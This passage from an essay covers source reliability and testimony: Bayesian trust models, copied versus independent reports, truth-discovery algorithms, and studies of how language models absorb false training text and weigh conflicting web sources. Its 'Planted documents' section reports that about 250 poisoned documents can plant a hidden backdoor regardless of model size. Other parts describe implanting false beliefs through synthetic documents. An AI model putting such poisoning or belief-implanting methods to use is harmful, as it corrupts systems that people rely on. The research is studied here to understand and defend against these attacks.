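| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

People seem to reason roughly like this. In experiments with simple scenarios, participants revised their view of the claim and of the source together. Merdes and colleagues cite such experiments, including those in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018). Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the Bovens and Hartmann model with sources that were independent or shared a background, and their results also support it as a description of how people reason.

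When used to find good sources, this method can make a reader trust a page less for being right. Suppose the bridge opened in 1931, but the reader is nearly sure it was 1950 and gives 1931 a probability of only 0.1. When a page correctly says 1931, her estimate of the probability that the page is reliable drops from 0.60 to 0.23. If the same page then reports something on which she has no opinion, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 instead of 4, so she learns less from a page that could have corrected her. She would have trusted the page more if it had repeated her mistake.

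It is still reasonable to judge sources by plausibility, since a page that dates a steel suspension bridge to 1066 should be trusted less. But this check, like any check on content, depends on what the reader already knows.

Merdes and colleagues tested how much agents gain by revising their trust in a source. They gave each simulated agent ten reports from a single source, and varied the source's accuracy from always wrong to always right. One agent used the Bovens and Hartmann model, adapted so that it revised its trust after every report. Another used a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which also allows for sources that are wrong more often than chance. A third kept its initial trust of about two-thirds throughout. When the agents had no prior opinion about the claim, all three were about equally accurate, so revising trust barely improved accuracy.

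None of them could recognise a consistent liar. An agent that begins with mild trust comes to believe the lies, and each further lie then agrees with what it already believes. Telling the agents how often claims of this kind were true helped Olsson's agent estimate the source's reliability, but improved the accuracy of its beliefs much less. Revising trust after each report also makes the final belief depend on the order of the reports, which is hard to defend as rational. A reader could avoid this by reconsidering all the reports together whenever a new one arrives, but then her revised trust in the source would not affect what she believes about the claim.

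Two people who see the same evidence can also move further apart simply because they started with different estimates of which sources are reliable. Henderson and Gebharter show this with a Bayesian model in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*. It can happen even if neither person's opinion on the question itself affects how they interpret the evidence.

### Copies and independent reports

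All three pages about the bridge give 1931. If they are independent, the reader can multiply their likelihood ratios. Starting from a probability of 0.5, three reports with a ratio of 4 give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of about 0.985. If two of the pages were copied from the third, they all count as one report, and the probability is 0.8. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports will think her chance of being wrong is 1 in 65 when it is 1 in 5.

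Goldman explains why with the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Write the combined ratio for two people, X and Y, who both assert a claim as a product:

[P(X asserts it if true) / P(X asserts it if false)] × [P(Y asserts it if X does and it is true) / P(Y asserts it if X does and it is false)]

If Y is a blind follower of X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y's report adds nothing. If Y repeats 80% of what X says, but is no more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one, the second bracket is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A blind follower is exactly as reliable as X, because he says the same things, but his agreement still adds no evidence.

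Y does add something if he would sometimes have caught X's mistake. He might have reached his view separately, as a second eyewitness does, or he might have heard X's reasons and looked for holes in them. Many cases on the web probably lie between copying and full independence. Suppose each of the other two sites has a 50% chance of copying the first site and otherwise does its own research, which is as good as the first site's. Then, if the first site has asserted 1931, each of the others asserts it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false, a ratio of 1.5.

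| How the three sites are related | Combined ratio | Probability of 1931 (0.5 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 0.985 |
| Two sites copy the first half the time | 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 | 0.90 |
| Two sites always copy the first | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 0.80 |

Copying can reverse the conclusion. Suppose three copies of one page say the bridge opened in 1931 and two independent, equally reliable pages say it didn't. Counting all five pages separately gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of 1931, but counting the three copies as one report gives 4 to 1 against.

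A lack of visible copying does not seem enough reason to presume that web pages are independent, since copying takes seconds and few pages give the source of a date. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that sources could be presumed independent unless there was a sign of copying, on the principle that a factor we know nothing about may be treated as irrelevant. Goldman disagreed because people who work on the same subject are very often influenced by the same third person, even when neither influences the other. Someone who trusts each page by default therefore needs a separate reason to think the pages are independent before she treats agreement among more of them as stronger evidence.

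David Coady disagrees with part of this in *When experts disagree* (2006). He accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions that are not independent can sometimes add weight, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. The disagreement matters for rumours, because people may decline to pass on one that sounds wrong. It matters less for a site that automatically reprints another's listings, because it would also have reprinted a wrong date.

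### Speakers with something to gain

So far an unreliable source has been one that makes mistakes or answers at random. A source may instead say whatever serves its interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies. If companies seldom publish bad news about a drug whatever its merits, their good news has a ratio near 1. (They may also prefer to pay for studies of drugs that already look promising, in which case the gap is a poorer measure of bias.)

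Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, proposed a way to calculate the discount. The speaker wants the listener to do something, such as sign up for a credit card, and chooses what to recommend according to a weighted sum:

joint reward = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

The weight λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker imagines a listener who takes recommendations at face value. The probability that he makes a given recommendation is proportional to exp(β × expected joint reward), where β measures how consistently he picks the option with the higher reward. To infer whether the card is good for her, the real listener again uses a likelihood ratio. She compares how likely this recommendation would be if the card were good for her with how likely it would be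 if the card were bad, given what she knows of the speaker's bonus and his concern for her.

One of two cards is worth one unit more to the listener than the other, but she has no idea which. The speaker imagines a naive listener who always follows his advice. He recommends the first card, for which he gets either no bonus or a bonus worth two units to him. With β = 2, the model gives these results.

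| Speaker's concern for the listener (λ) | Bonus | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the recommended card is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | Two units | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | None | 6.0 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | Two units | 4.6 | 0.82 |

The bonus makes the half-selfish speaker's advice almost useless as evidence, because he would probably have recommended the card even if it were bad for the listener. It only slightly weakens the advice of someone who cares mostly about the listener.

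In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 American adults judged recommendations about credit cards, houses and medicines. In the credit card case, the advice came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who stood to earn between nothing and $1,000. Average judgements correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99. However, a crude rule that subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence explained the answers about as well.

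A further experiment with 555 people tested the model against the crude rule when the speaker and listener gained together, for example by splitting the referral bonus. The model predicts that a bigger bonus should then make the advice more credible, whereas the crude rule predicts the opposite. Participants did trust the advice more when the bonus was bigger. The paper acknowledges that people might still be switching between simple rules to suit the situation. The experimenters also told participants exactly what each speaker would earn, and excluded 83 people who had not understood that the speaker and listener gained together, whereas a reader of the hotel's website usually has to guess at both the incentive and the goodwill. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has since used the model as a standard for language models.

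### Algorithms that rated web sources

Computer scientists who tried to build databases from web pages that contradicted each other didn't know which sources were reliable. Methods from their field, truth discovery, estimate the reliability of sources and the truth of claims together. An early method called TruthFinder alternated between rating each source by how credible its claims were and using those ratings to update the credibility of the claims.

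Google researchers applied the same idea to a large part of the web. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, started with 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion pages. Leaving aside errors by those programs, the method works as follows:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, by default 0.8.
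2. For each question, let every source vote for the answer it gives. A source with accuracy *a* gets a vote of ln(*na*/(1 − *a*)), where *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. Convert the totals into probabilities.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Each vote is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so adding votes multiplies the ratios. In the paper's example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong answers, each vote is worth 2.7. The totals are 10.8 and 5.4, which makes the probability of "American" 0.995. The probability is this high because sources that don't copy each other rarely give the same wrong answer by chance.

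Some of the extraction programs had misread the pages, so counting every combination of page and program as a separate source gives twelve votes for each nationality. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated the accuracy of the programs too, so that a page did not lose credit for a program's mistake.

The default of 0.8 is an anti-reductionist starting point. The researchers also tried basing each source's starting value on its record, by checking its facts against Freebase, a large public database. This roughly halved the error in judging whether facts were true, from 0.105 to 0.054 on their measure. But Freebase also supplied many of the answers they scored against, so the improvement is probably overstated.

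The researchers estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages. The scores were almost uncorrelated with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the lower half for accuracy. The researchers also examined 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Some of the others scored high because of trivial facts. For example, a site about Hindi films could score high by repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi.

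Earlier work had detected copying by looking for shared mistakes, since two accurate sites will agree without any contact, but two sites with the same odd errors probably have a common source. Dong and colleagues could not run such checks over billions of pages. Without them, a false claim that enough sites have copied looks true, and the sites that repeat it look accurate. The simulated agent had the same problem with the liar, except that it relied on its own opinion instead of the majority's.

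Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found the same failure when the sources are language models. She gave multiple-choice questions to 13 AI agents built on only five models. On a test of general knowledge, the largest group, six agents sharing one model, was the least accurate. Traditional truth-discovery methods did worse than a simple majority vote, and rated this group the most reliable because its members agreed with each other. Detecting copies by their shared mistakes also fails here, because when the copies form the majority, their answers are treated as correct.

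Counting each group as about one vote, instead of using a majority vote, raised accuracy from 62% to 72% on 160 questions and from 67% to 71% on 10,000. But it lowered accuracy whenever the largest group was also the best, and Berti-Equille found no way to tell when it would help without knowing some of the answers. With 20 known answers, picking the single best agent beat every method of combining agents on three of the four tests.

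Language models now also do some of the work of these algorithms. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, gave a model conflicting records about books, films and flights and asked it which values were right. With suitable prompts, it did better than four older methods on all three sets. The scores may overstate its skill at weighing sources, because a model may already remember facts such as who wrote a book.

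The older algorithms also suit a different task. They go over a whole collection of claims repeatedly before settling on an answer. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that a live system has to decide about a single new claim immediately. Some newer tools ignore source reliability. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a method that detects when an answer's supporting documents contradict each other, but treats an authoritative reference and a conspiracy site alike. When the researchers had a model rate the documents' trustworthiness before rewriting its answers, the score on one test rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

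## How training teaches a model which text to believe

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns only to predict what text comes next. Unlike the truth-discovery algorithms, it keeps no accuracy scores for its sources at this stage.

### What happens to a false sentence

A training program shows the model a stretch of text, and the model gives a probability to every word that might follow. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The program then looks up the word that does follow and computes a penalty:

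penalty = −log P(actual next word | the words before it)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the penalty for its prediction would have been slightly smaller. It adjusts them in the same way for "The bridge opened in 1931" whether or not that sentence is true, because there is no step in which the model accepts or rejects the sentence.

Suppose four pages give the opening date in sentences that are identical except for the year, which is 1931 on three pages and 1950 on one. If the model gives 1931 a probability of *p* and 1950 the rest, its average penalty is −¾ log *p* − ¼ log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* is ¾. The ideal predictor therefore gives each date a probability equal to its share of the pages. Real models learn common facts much better than rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*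 (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it.

This looks like Reid's credulity, but the model may only be learning what people write. Reid's child, told that there is milk in the fridge, expects to find milk there. A model that predicts 1931 three times out of four may have learned about the pages it was trained on but nothing about the bridge. Similarly, a model that can finish the rhyme about the cow jumping over the moon doesn't necessarily believe that it happened. One way to distinguish belief from a record of what people write is to test whether the model uses a false claim on tasks that don't ask for it.

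Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this by further training a finished model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the models tasks where the temperature mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models generally used the false claims in such tasks and defended them when another model argued against them. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were much more fragile. A model trained on that law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

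Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a much weaker effect on decisions. They trained eight models on bare statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", a thousand for each country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used their answers to pick one of eight cards. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with models trained on false statements than with models trained on true ones. It also picked other wrong cities more often, so the share of correct picks fell by up to 26 points.

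The two results probably differ partly because of the training documents. Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrases of one text worked about as well as varied documents when they asked the model about a claim directly, but much less well when the model had to apply the claim elsewhere. A model may learn only to reproduce a sentence repeated in one form, but it comes to use a claim like a belief when the claim appears in recipes, textbooks and news stories.

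Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The posts reported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Although the posts made up under 2% of the training text, models trained on them mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts. Changing the number to 24 but keeping the wording about arrests did not remove the story.

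### Whether truth has an advantage

If a model only repeated claims as often as they appear in its training text, it would be as reliable as that text. Learning to predict text might still favour true claims, because they are consistent with one another and mistakes are often haphazard.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution half its probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% when the errors were random, but about 49% when the wrong solutions consistently followed a single false rule, so correct solutions had no advantage in that case. Models with up to three billion parameters gave similar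 results.

The usual measure would have made the advantage look much larger. It compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and counts how often the model prefers the correct one, which in this experiment was 87% of the time. But if wrong solutions take ten forms, a model that copies frequencies gives each of them only 5% of the probability, and the correct solution wins with 50%. A consistent error isn't split this way, so it wins when it is more common than the correct answer. Krestnikov's models preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when it appeared in 60% of the text, and in 90% when it appeared in 80%.

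These results come from toy models, which did somewhat favor the truth over one false rule of a different kind. Still, the general pattern suggests that training won't reliably filter out popular misconceptions or dates copied from a single old leaflet, because such errors are consistent.

Models might do better by judging a whole document. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that false statements tend to occur together, so a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat. A model that notices the first falsehood can predict the second better. In their simplified setting, a text makes two statements, which are both correct with probability ρ and otherwise both random. If there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of text it is reading reduces the model's average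 penalty on the second statement by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is a whole bit when half the texts are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small networks trained on such texts first memorised the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true texts from false ones, although nobody had labelled them.

This means that tracking something like reliability helps a model predict text, but "true" here means the most frequent answer in the training text. The signal therefore has the same weakness as judging a page by whether it agrees with what you already believe. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also indirect. It comes from labels that record whether a news article presents an event as having happened. Two events labelled false occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict.

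*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test of whether a model classifies claims by their truth or by how plausible they sound. The test gives the model examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then has to classify common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility instead of steadily improving.

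### Choosing and labelling the text

Prediction does little to favour true statements, so developers try to improve the text before the model reads it. Filtering can raise *a*, the share of true statements. Suppose 80% of the statements in a collection are true, and a filter keeps 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. The share of true statements rises to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.06), or 89%. A filter that responds only to style, and keeps half of the true statements and half of the false ones, leaves the share at 80%.

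The best-known early filters selected for quality in a broad sense. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI chose the training text for GPT-3. A classifier scored web pages by how much they resembled a reference collection that included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. OpenAI also gave some sources extra weight by repeating them. During training, GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average, but through less than half of the filtered web pages. Because a language model learns from frequencies, repeating a source has much the same effect as adding other sources that agree with it.

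*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo et al., 2024) went further in the same direction. It had a language model rate pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on those ratings, which kept about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Such a filter will remove a good deal of spam and rumour, but it can easily keep a tidy town history that gives the wrong date for a bridge, and it may remove a badly written forum post that gives the right one. The filter also relies on testimony, because it inherits the judgements of Reddit users, encyclopedia editors and whoever wrote the text the rating model learned from.

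Developers can instead keep a document and tell the model where it came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues summarise early work by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who put a fixed string in front of useful documents and found that models then answered questions about them better. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) developed this into a practical method that puts each page's web address in front of its text for the first 90% of training, and leaves it out for the last 10% so that the model also works without it.

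*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained on 60 billion tokens of text labelled with web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without the addresses, averaged over nine tests. Labels for topic or quality did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer-grained quality scores did help, though combining them with addresses added nothing. Labels can also hurt performance on short prompts. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that a model always given labels in training was worse at inferring the kind of text from a few words.

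Learning faster doesn't necessarily make a model better at judging sources. A web address may help simply because it indicates the topic and style of the text that follows, and a model can predict a conspiracy site's text more accurately without trusting it any less.

### Whether models learn to rely on better sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested judgement about sources more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people made-up names and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. Definitions linked each name to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Questions and answers gave facts about the named person, such as that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which acted as source labels. Definitions with one label always agreed with the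 answers, and definitions with the other never did.

In a second stage, the model read definitions of new names with both labels but no questions or answers about them, so nothing rewarded it for treating the labels differently. When the researchers then asked about the new names, its answers matched the definitions with the reliable label more often than the others. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, and it disappeared when the labels had been unrelated to accuracy. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

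When the researchers asked directly who a name stood for, the model did better on definitions with a label it had never seen than on those with the reliable label. It seems to have trusted sources by default and learned from bad experience to trust one of them less, rather than learned to trust the good one. Reid described growing up in the same way. But when the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable label, and they could not explain the difference.

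The 2025 follow-up by Slocum and colleagues found, discouragingly, that the source of a false claim made no difference to how strongly the model believed it. They had rewritten their invented documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's belief on some tests. They also put a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, but this weakened belief in only the most absurd claims. Yet the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them.

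The two studies only partly contradict each other. Krasheninnikov's labels had predicted accuracy perfectly in earlier training, whereas a famous name in ordinary text is a much weaker guide. A good source may also have had little to add when 40,000 documents all supported the same claim. Still, a warning that the whole document is false is about as strong a reason to disbelieve it as a reader could get, and for plausible claims it had little or no effect.

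Models learn about the reputations of sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models that handle both images and text have learned expectations about the credibility of eight news outlets, and that these correlate with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose judgements are themselves contested. A model can therefore use an outlet's reputation when it assesses an article, even if it learned just as much from unreliable outlets during training. Models seem more likely to take a source's reliability into account when they read a page to answer a question than while training is changing their parameters.

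### Evidence that does not come from testimony

The argument from childhood, that a small child gains knowledge from her parents before she could check their record, applies even more strongly to a model. The child can at least check some claims herself, for example by opening the fridge. A model begins pretraining with random parameters and learns almost everything from what people have written. Some of the text is not testimony, such as instrument readings and program output, and many models also learn from photographs. But people selected and described most of this material, and the model cannot check it against the world. It can compare one text with another, but that is the circular checking in which Alice's word rests on Bill's and Bill's on Carly's.

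A strict reductionist would conclude that a model that has only been pretrained has no justified beliefs, if it has beliefs at all. If Fricker's exemption for young children depends on the people around them, a similar exemption for a model would depend on how well its developers choose and filter its training text.

Later training can also supply evidence that does not depend on anyone's word, such as whether a program crashes. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The check may run a program against a set of tests, or pass a proof to software that verifies every step. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in 2025 that such rewards could raise the share of problems its model R1-Zero solved in an American mathematics competition from about 16%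 to over 70%, without worked examples in this stage of training.

Training on automatically checked answers still relies on some human testimony. DeepSeek's computer compared answers with a key that people had written. Programmers write the tests for code, and a faulty program can pass if the tests are incomplete. Proof-checking software relies on people least, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. This reliance is far smaller than in pretraining, because a few trusted items can check an unlimited number of attempts.

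The same method works in some areas beyond mathematics and code. Games have definite winners, simulations can test an engineering design, and laboratory equipment can detect whether a reaction worked. Forecasts, such as a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe, can be checked against what happens, though a model usually learns the outcome from a news report. A model that can calculate can also catch some errors in ordinary pages. If a page says that a bridge opened in 1931 and celebrated its 75th anniversary in 2016, at least one of the figures is wrong.

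But a program can't check the date the bridge opened by rerunning the event. A developer could train a model to search the web and reward it for finding the right date, and the model might learn which kinds of page tend to be accurate. This would give it the sort of track record that a local reductionist asks for. The answer key would still come from other documents, so the training would reduce the amount of unchecked testimony without removing it. If another language model grades the answers instead, as often happens where no key exists, the reward is more testimony.

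Practice on checkable problems doesn't seem to make models question what they have read either. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before answering, on six false claims. Telling it to think critically and giving it more and more room to reason barely changed how often it stood by the claims. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suspect that current training for reasoning gives models no incentive to challenge their own beliefs.

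### Planted documents

A developer who trusts training text by default risks letting a small number of bad documents plant a fault in the model, even when good documents vastly outnumber them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents designed to plant a hidden fault. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The fault took hold even in the largest models, which trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

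The largest model trained on about 600,000 times as much ordinary text as planted text, whereas Reid credited great liars with a hundred truths per lie. A high average level of honesty therefore does not make it safe to trust everything if someone can choose what to plant and the effect depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share.

The experiment tested a hidden behaviour rather than belief in a false statement. The behaviour appeared only in a situation that ordinary text does not contain, so no ordinary text competed with the planted documents. When texts disagree about the same question, their relative numbers do matter, as Krestnikov's models showed. Few people could publish enough pages to outnumber those that call Paris the capital of France. But the opening date of a small town's bridge may appear on only a dozen pages, so the size of the rest of the web gives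 little protection against a false date.

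## How models weigh web sources that disagree

When a model answers from the web, the pages it finds are added to its context, the text it works from when it writes an answer. Its parameters don't change. The pages may disagree about, for example, whether a bridge opened in 1931 or 1950. A careful reader would consider what kind of source each page is, how often that source has been right, whether its figures make sense and what its author stands to gain. Researchers test whether models do the same by changing one of these cues at a time and checking whether the answer changes.

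### Source type

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models prefer some kinds of source to others. To stop the models from answering from memory, the researchers asked about invented people, buildings, products and events. They made 7,440 pairs of descriptions that differed in one detail. For example, one table might give a building's capacity as 250 and the other as 280. Both values were plausible, and the model had to choose one.

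The researchers invented the sources too, because a model may have learned something about a real newspaper's politics. They made up government agencies (such as the civil registry of a fictional place), newspapers, named individuals, and social media users with handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. They tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

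The measure compares the model's answer with and without the sources:

source preference = P(answer | both sources named) − P(answer | no sources named)

Suppose a model assigns 250 a probability of 0.5 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.7 when the table with 250 is attributed to a civil registry and the table with 280 to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair of tables in both orders because many models favour the first or the second table whatever it contains.

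All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to a claim marked as having none. The models largely agreed in ranking government agencies as most credible, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

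This order makes sense for many questions, since a civil registry is probably more reliable on dates of birth than an anonymous account. But no order is right for every subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They describe the order without recommending it.

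The models also chose between the two values too readily. When the researchers added the option of saying that the question could not be answered, most models rarely took it, even when neither table had a source and nothing favoured either value. The three OLMo-2 models gave this option an average probability of 1.3% or less. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest probability, 59%, which fell once the tables had sources.

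### Repetition

A model's preference for better sources helps little if a worse source can override it by repeating a claim. Schuster and colleagues tested this by giving models conflicting claims from a government agency and social media users in three arrangements. They measured how far each arrangement moved the models towards the social media claim, compared with a baseline of one user against the agency.

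| Social media side | What it adds | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | A second person and a second copy | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | A second person | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | A second copy | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice, but they stayed with the government's claim when two users shared one table. Repeating the table moved the models about five times as far as adding a second user did. The second user should have had more influence, because that person may have checked the facts independently, and a repeated table adds no evidence.

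People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect. They tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, and repetition can outweigh what they know about the source. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference.

Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and trained a copy of it to answer as if repeated tables appeared only once. Training minimised a weighted sum of two differences:

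loss = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

Here D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the copy close to the original model's preferences when nothing is repeated. The second penalises the copy if repetition changes its answer. The training examples used newspapers and individuals, and the tests used government agencies and social media users, so the copy had to apply what it had learned to new kinds of source.

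The researchers combined this training with an instruction to consider credibility. When they tested a government claim against a repeated claim with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept most of its preference for the government, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When they tested the government against social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

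These improvements are large, but they come from one small model and an artificial task. The repeated tables were identical, so a program could have deleted the duplicates. Web pages that make the same claim usually word it differently, and the reader has to work out whether one copied the other. The experiment did not test whether the trained model could do that, or whether it had learned to ignore agreement between independent sources. The models also had to choose an answer without first reasoning step by step.

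A later experiment suggests that the effect of repetition varies a good deal between models. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, had four models act as social media users and scroll through five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed. Each model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, and in separate runs for importance, interest and sentiment. If repetition raised all four ratings, the model was responding to familiarity in general.

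A small Gemma 3 model rated repeated statements as truer, and a Qwen2.5 model rated them higher on every measure. Llama 3.1 rated them as slightly truer, while GPT-5-nano, the only OpenAI model, did not and was slightly sceptical of repeated posts. Rating a statement is a different task from choosing between two that conflict, so repetition might still affect GPT-5-nano when sources disagree.

### Reputation

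A model could rank governments above social media users and still be unable to tell a good news site from a bad one. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (*Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested whether models can tell news sites apart, using 132 real sites whose reliability other researchers had scored. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984. After each answer, they told the model that a particular site gave a certain figure and asked it to answer again. The site's figure was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the correct one.

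Models showed little sign of taking a site's reliability into account. They revised their answers more for the more reliable of two sites in only 51–52% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. The size of the revision was almost uncorrelated with a site's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). The results were similar when the researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed what the site said.

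When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate a site's reliability before revising their answers, the ratings were partly accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. Even after the models had rated the sites, their revisions had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings. So the models rated some sites inaccurately and also made limited use of those ratings.

Larger and newer models, including GPT-5, were better at resisting figures that would make their answers less accurate, but no better at distinguishing between sources. They seem to have improved at checking claims against what they already know. This helps least on questions they know little about, which are the ones they most need the web to answer.

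The test may be somewhat unfair. A news site's general reputation is weak evidence about the number of teachers in Angola, so a model could reasonably give it little weight. Ignoring a source's record of accuracy on the same kind of report would be harder to justify.

### Track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models a record of each source's past accuracy. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios about matters such as where an object is, who has it or which version of a document is current. In the main test, two observers give conflicting reports. The model is told that trusted checks confirmed seven of one observer's last eight reports, but only four of the other's.

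Each scenario has two versions, which are identical except that the observers exchange records. The history-swap effect is the difference this makes to the model's choice. If one observer supports answer A and the other supports answer B, the effect is:

P(model chooses B | B's observer has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's observer has the better record)

An effect of 100 percentage points means that the model always chooses the answer from the observer with the better record, and an effect of 0 means that the records make no difference. Zhang and colleagues do not mark either choice as correct, because the scenario does not establish which observer is right. But Bayes' theorem gives a rough standard. If the records are accurate estimates of reliability and nothing else favours either observer, the odds are (7/8 × 4/8) / (1/8 × 4/8), or 7 to 1, in favour of the observer with the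 better record. A model that always chose the likelier answer would show an effect of 100 points, and one that chose each answer in proportion to its probability of being true would show an effect of 75.

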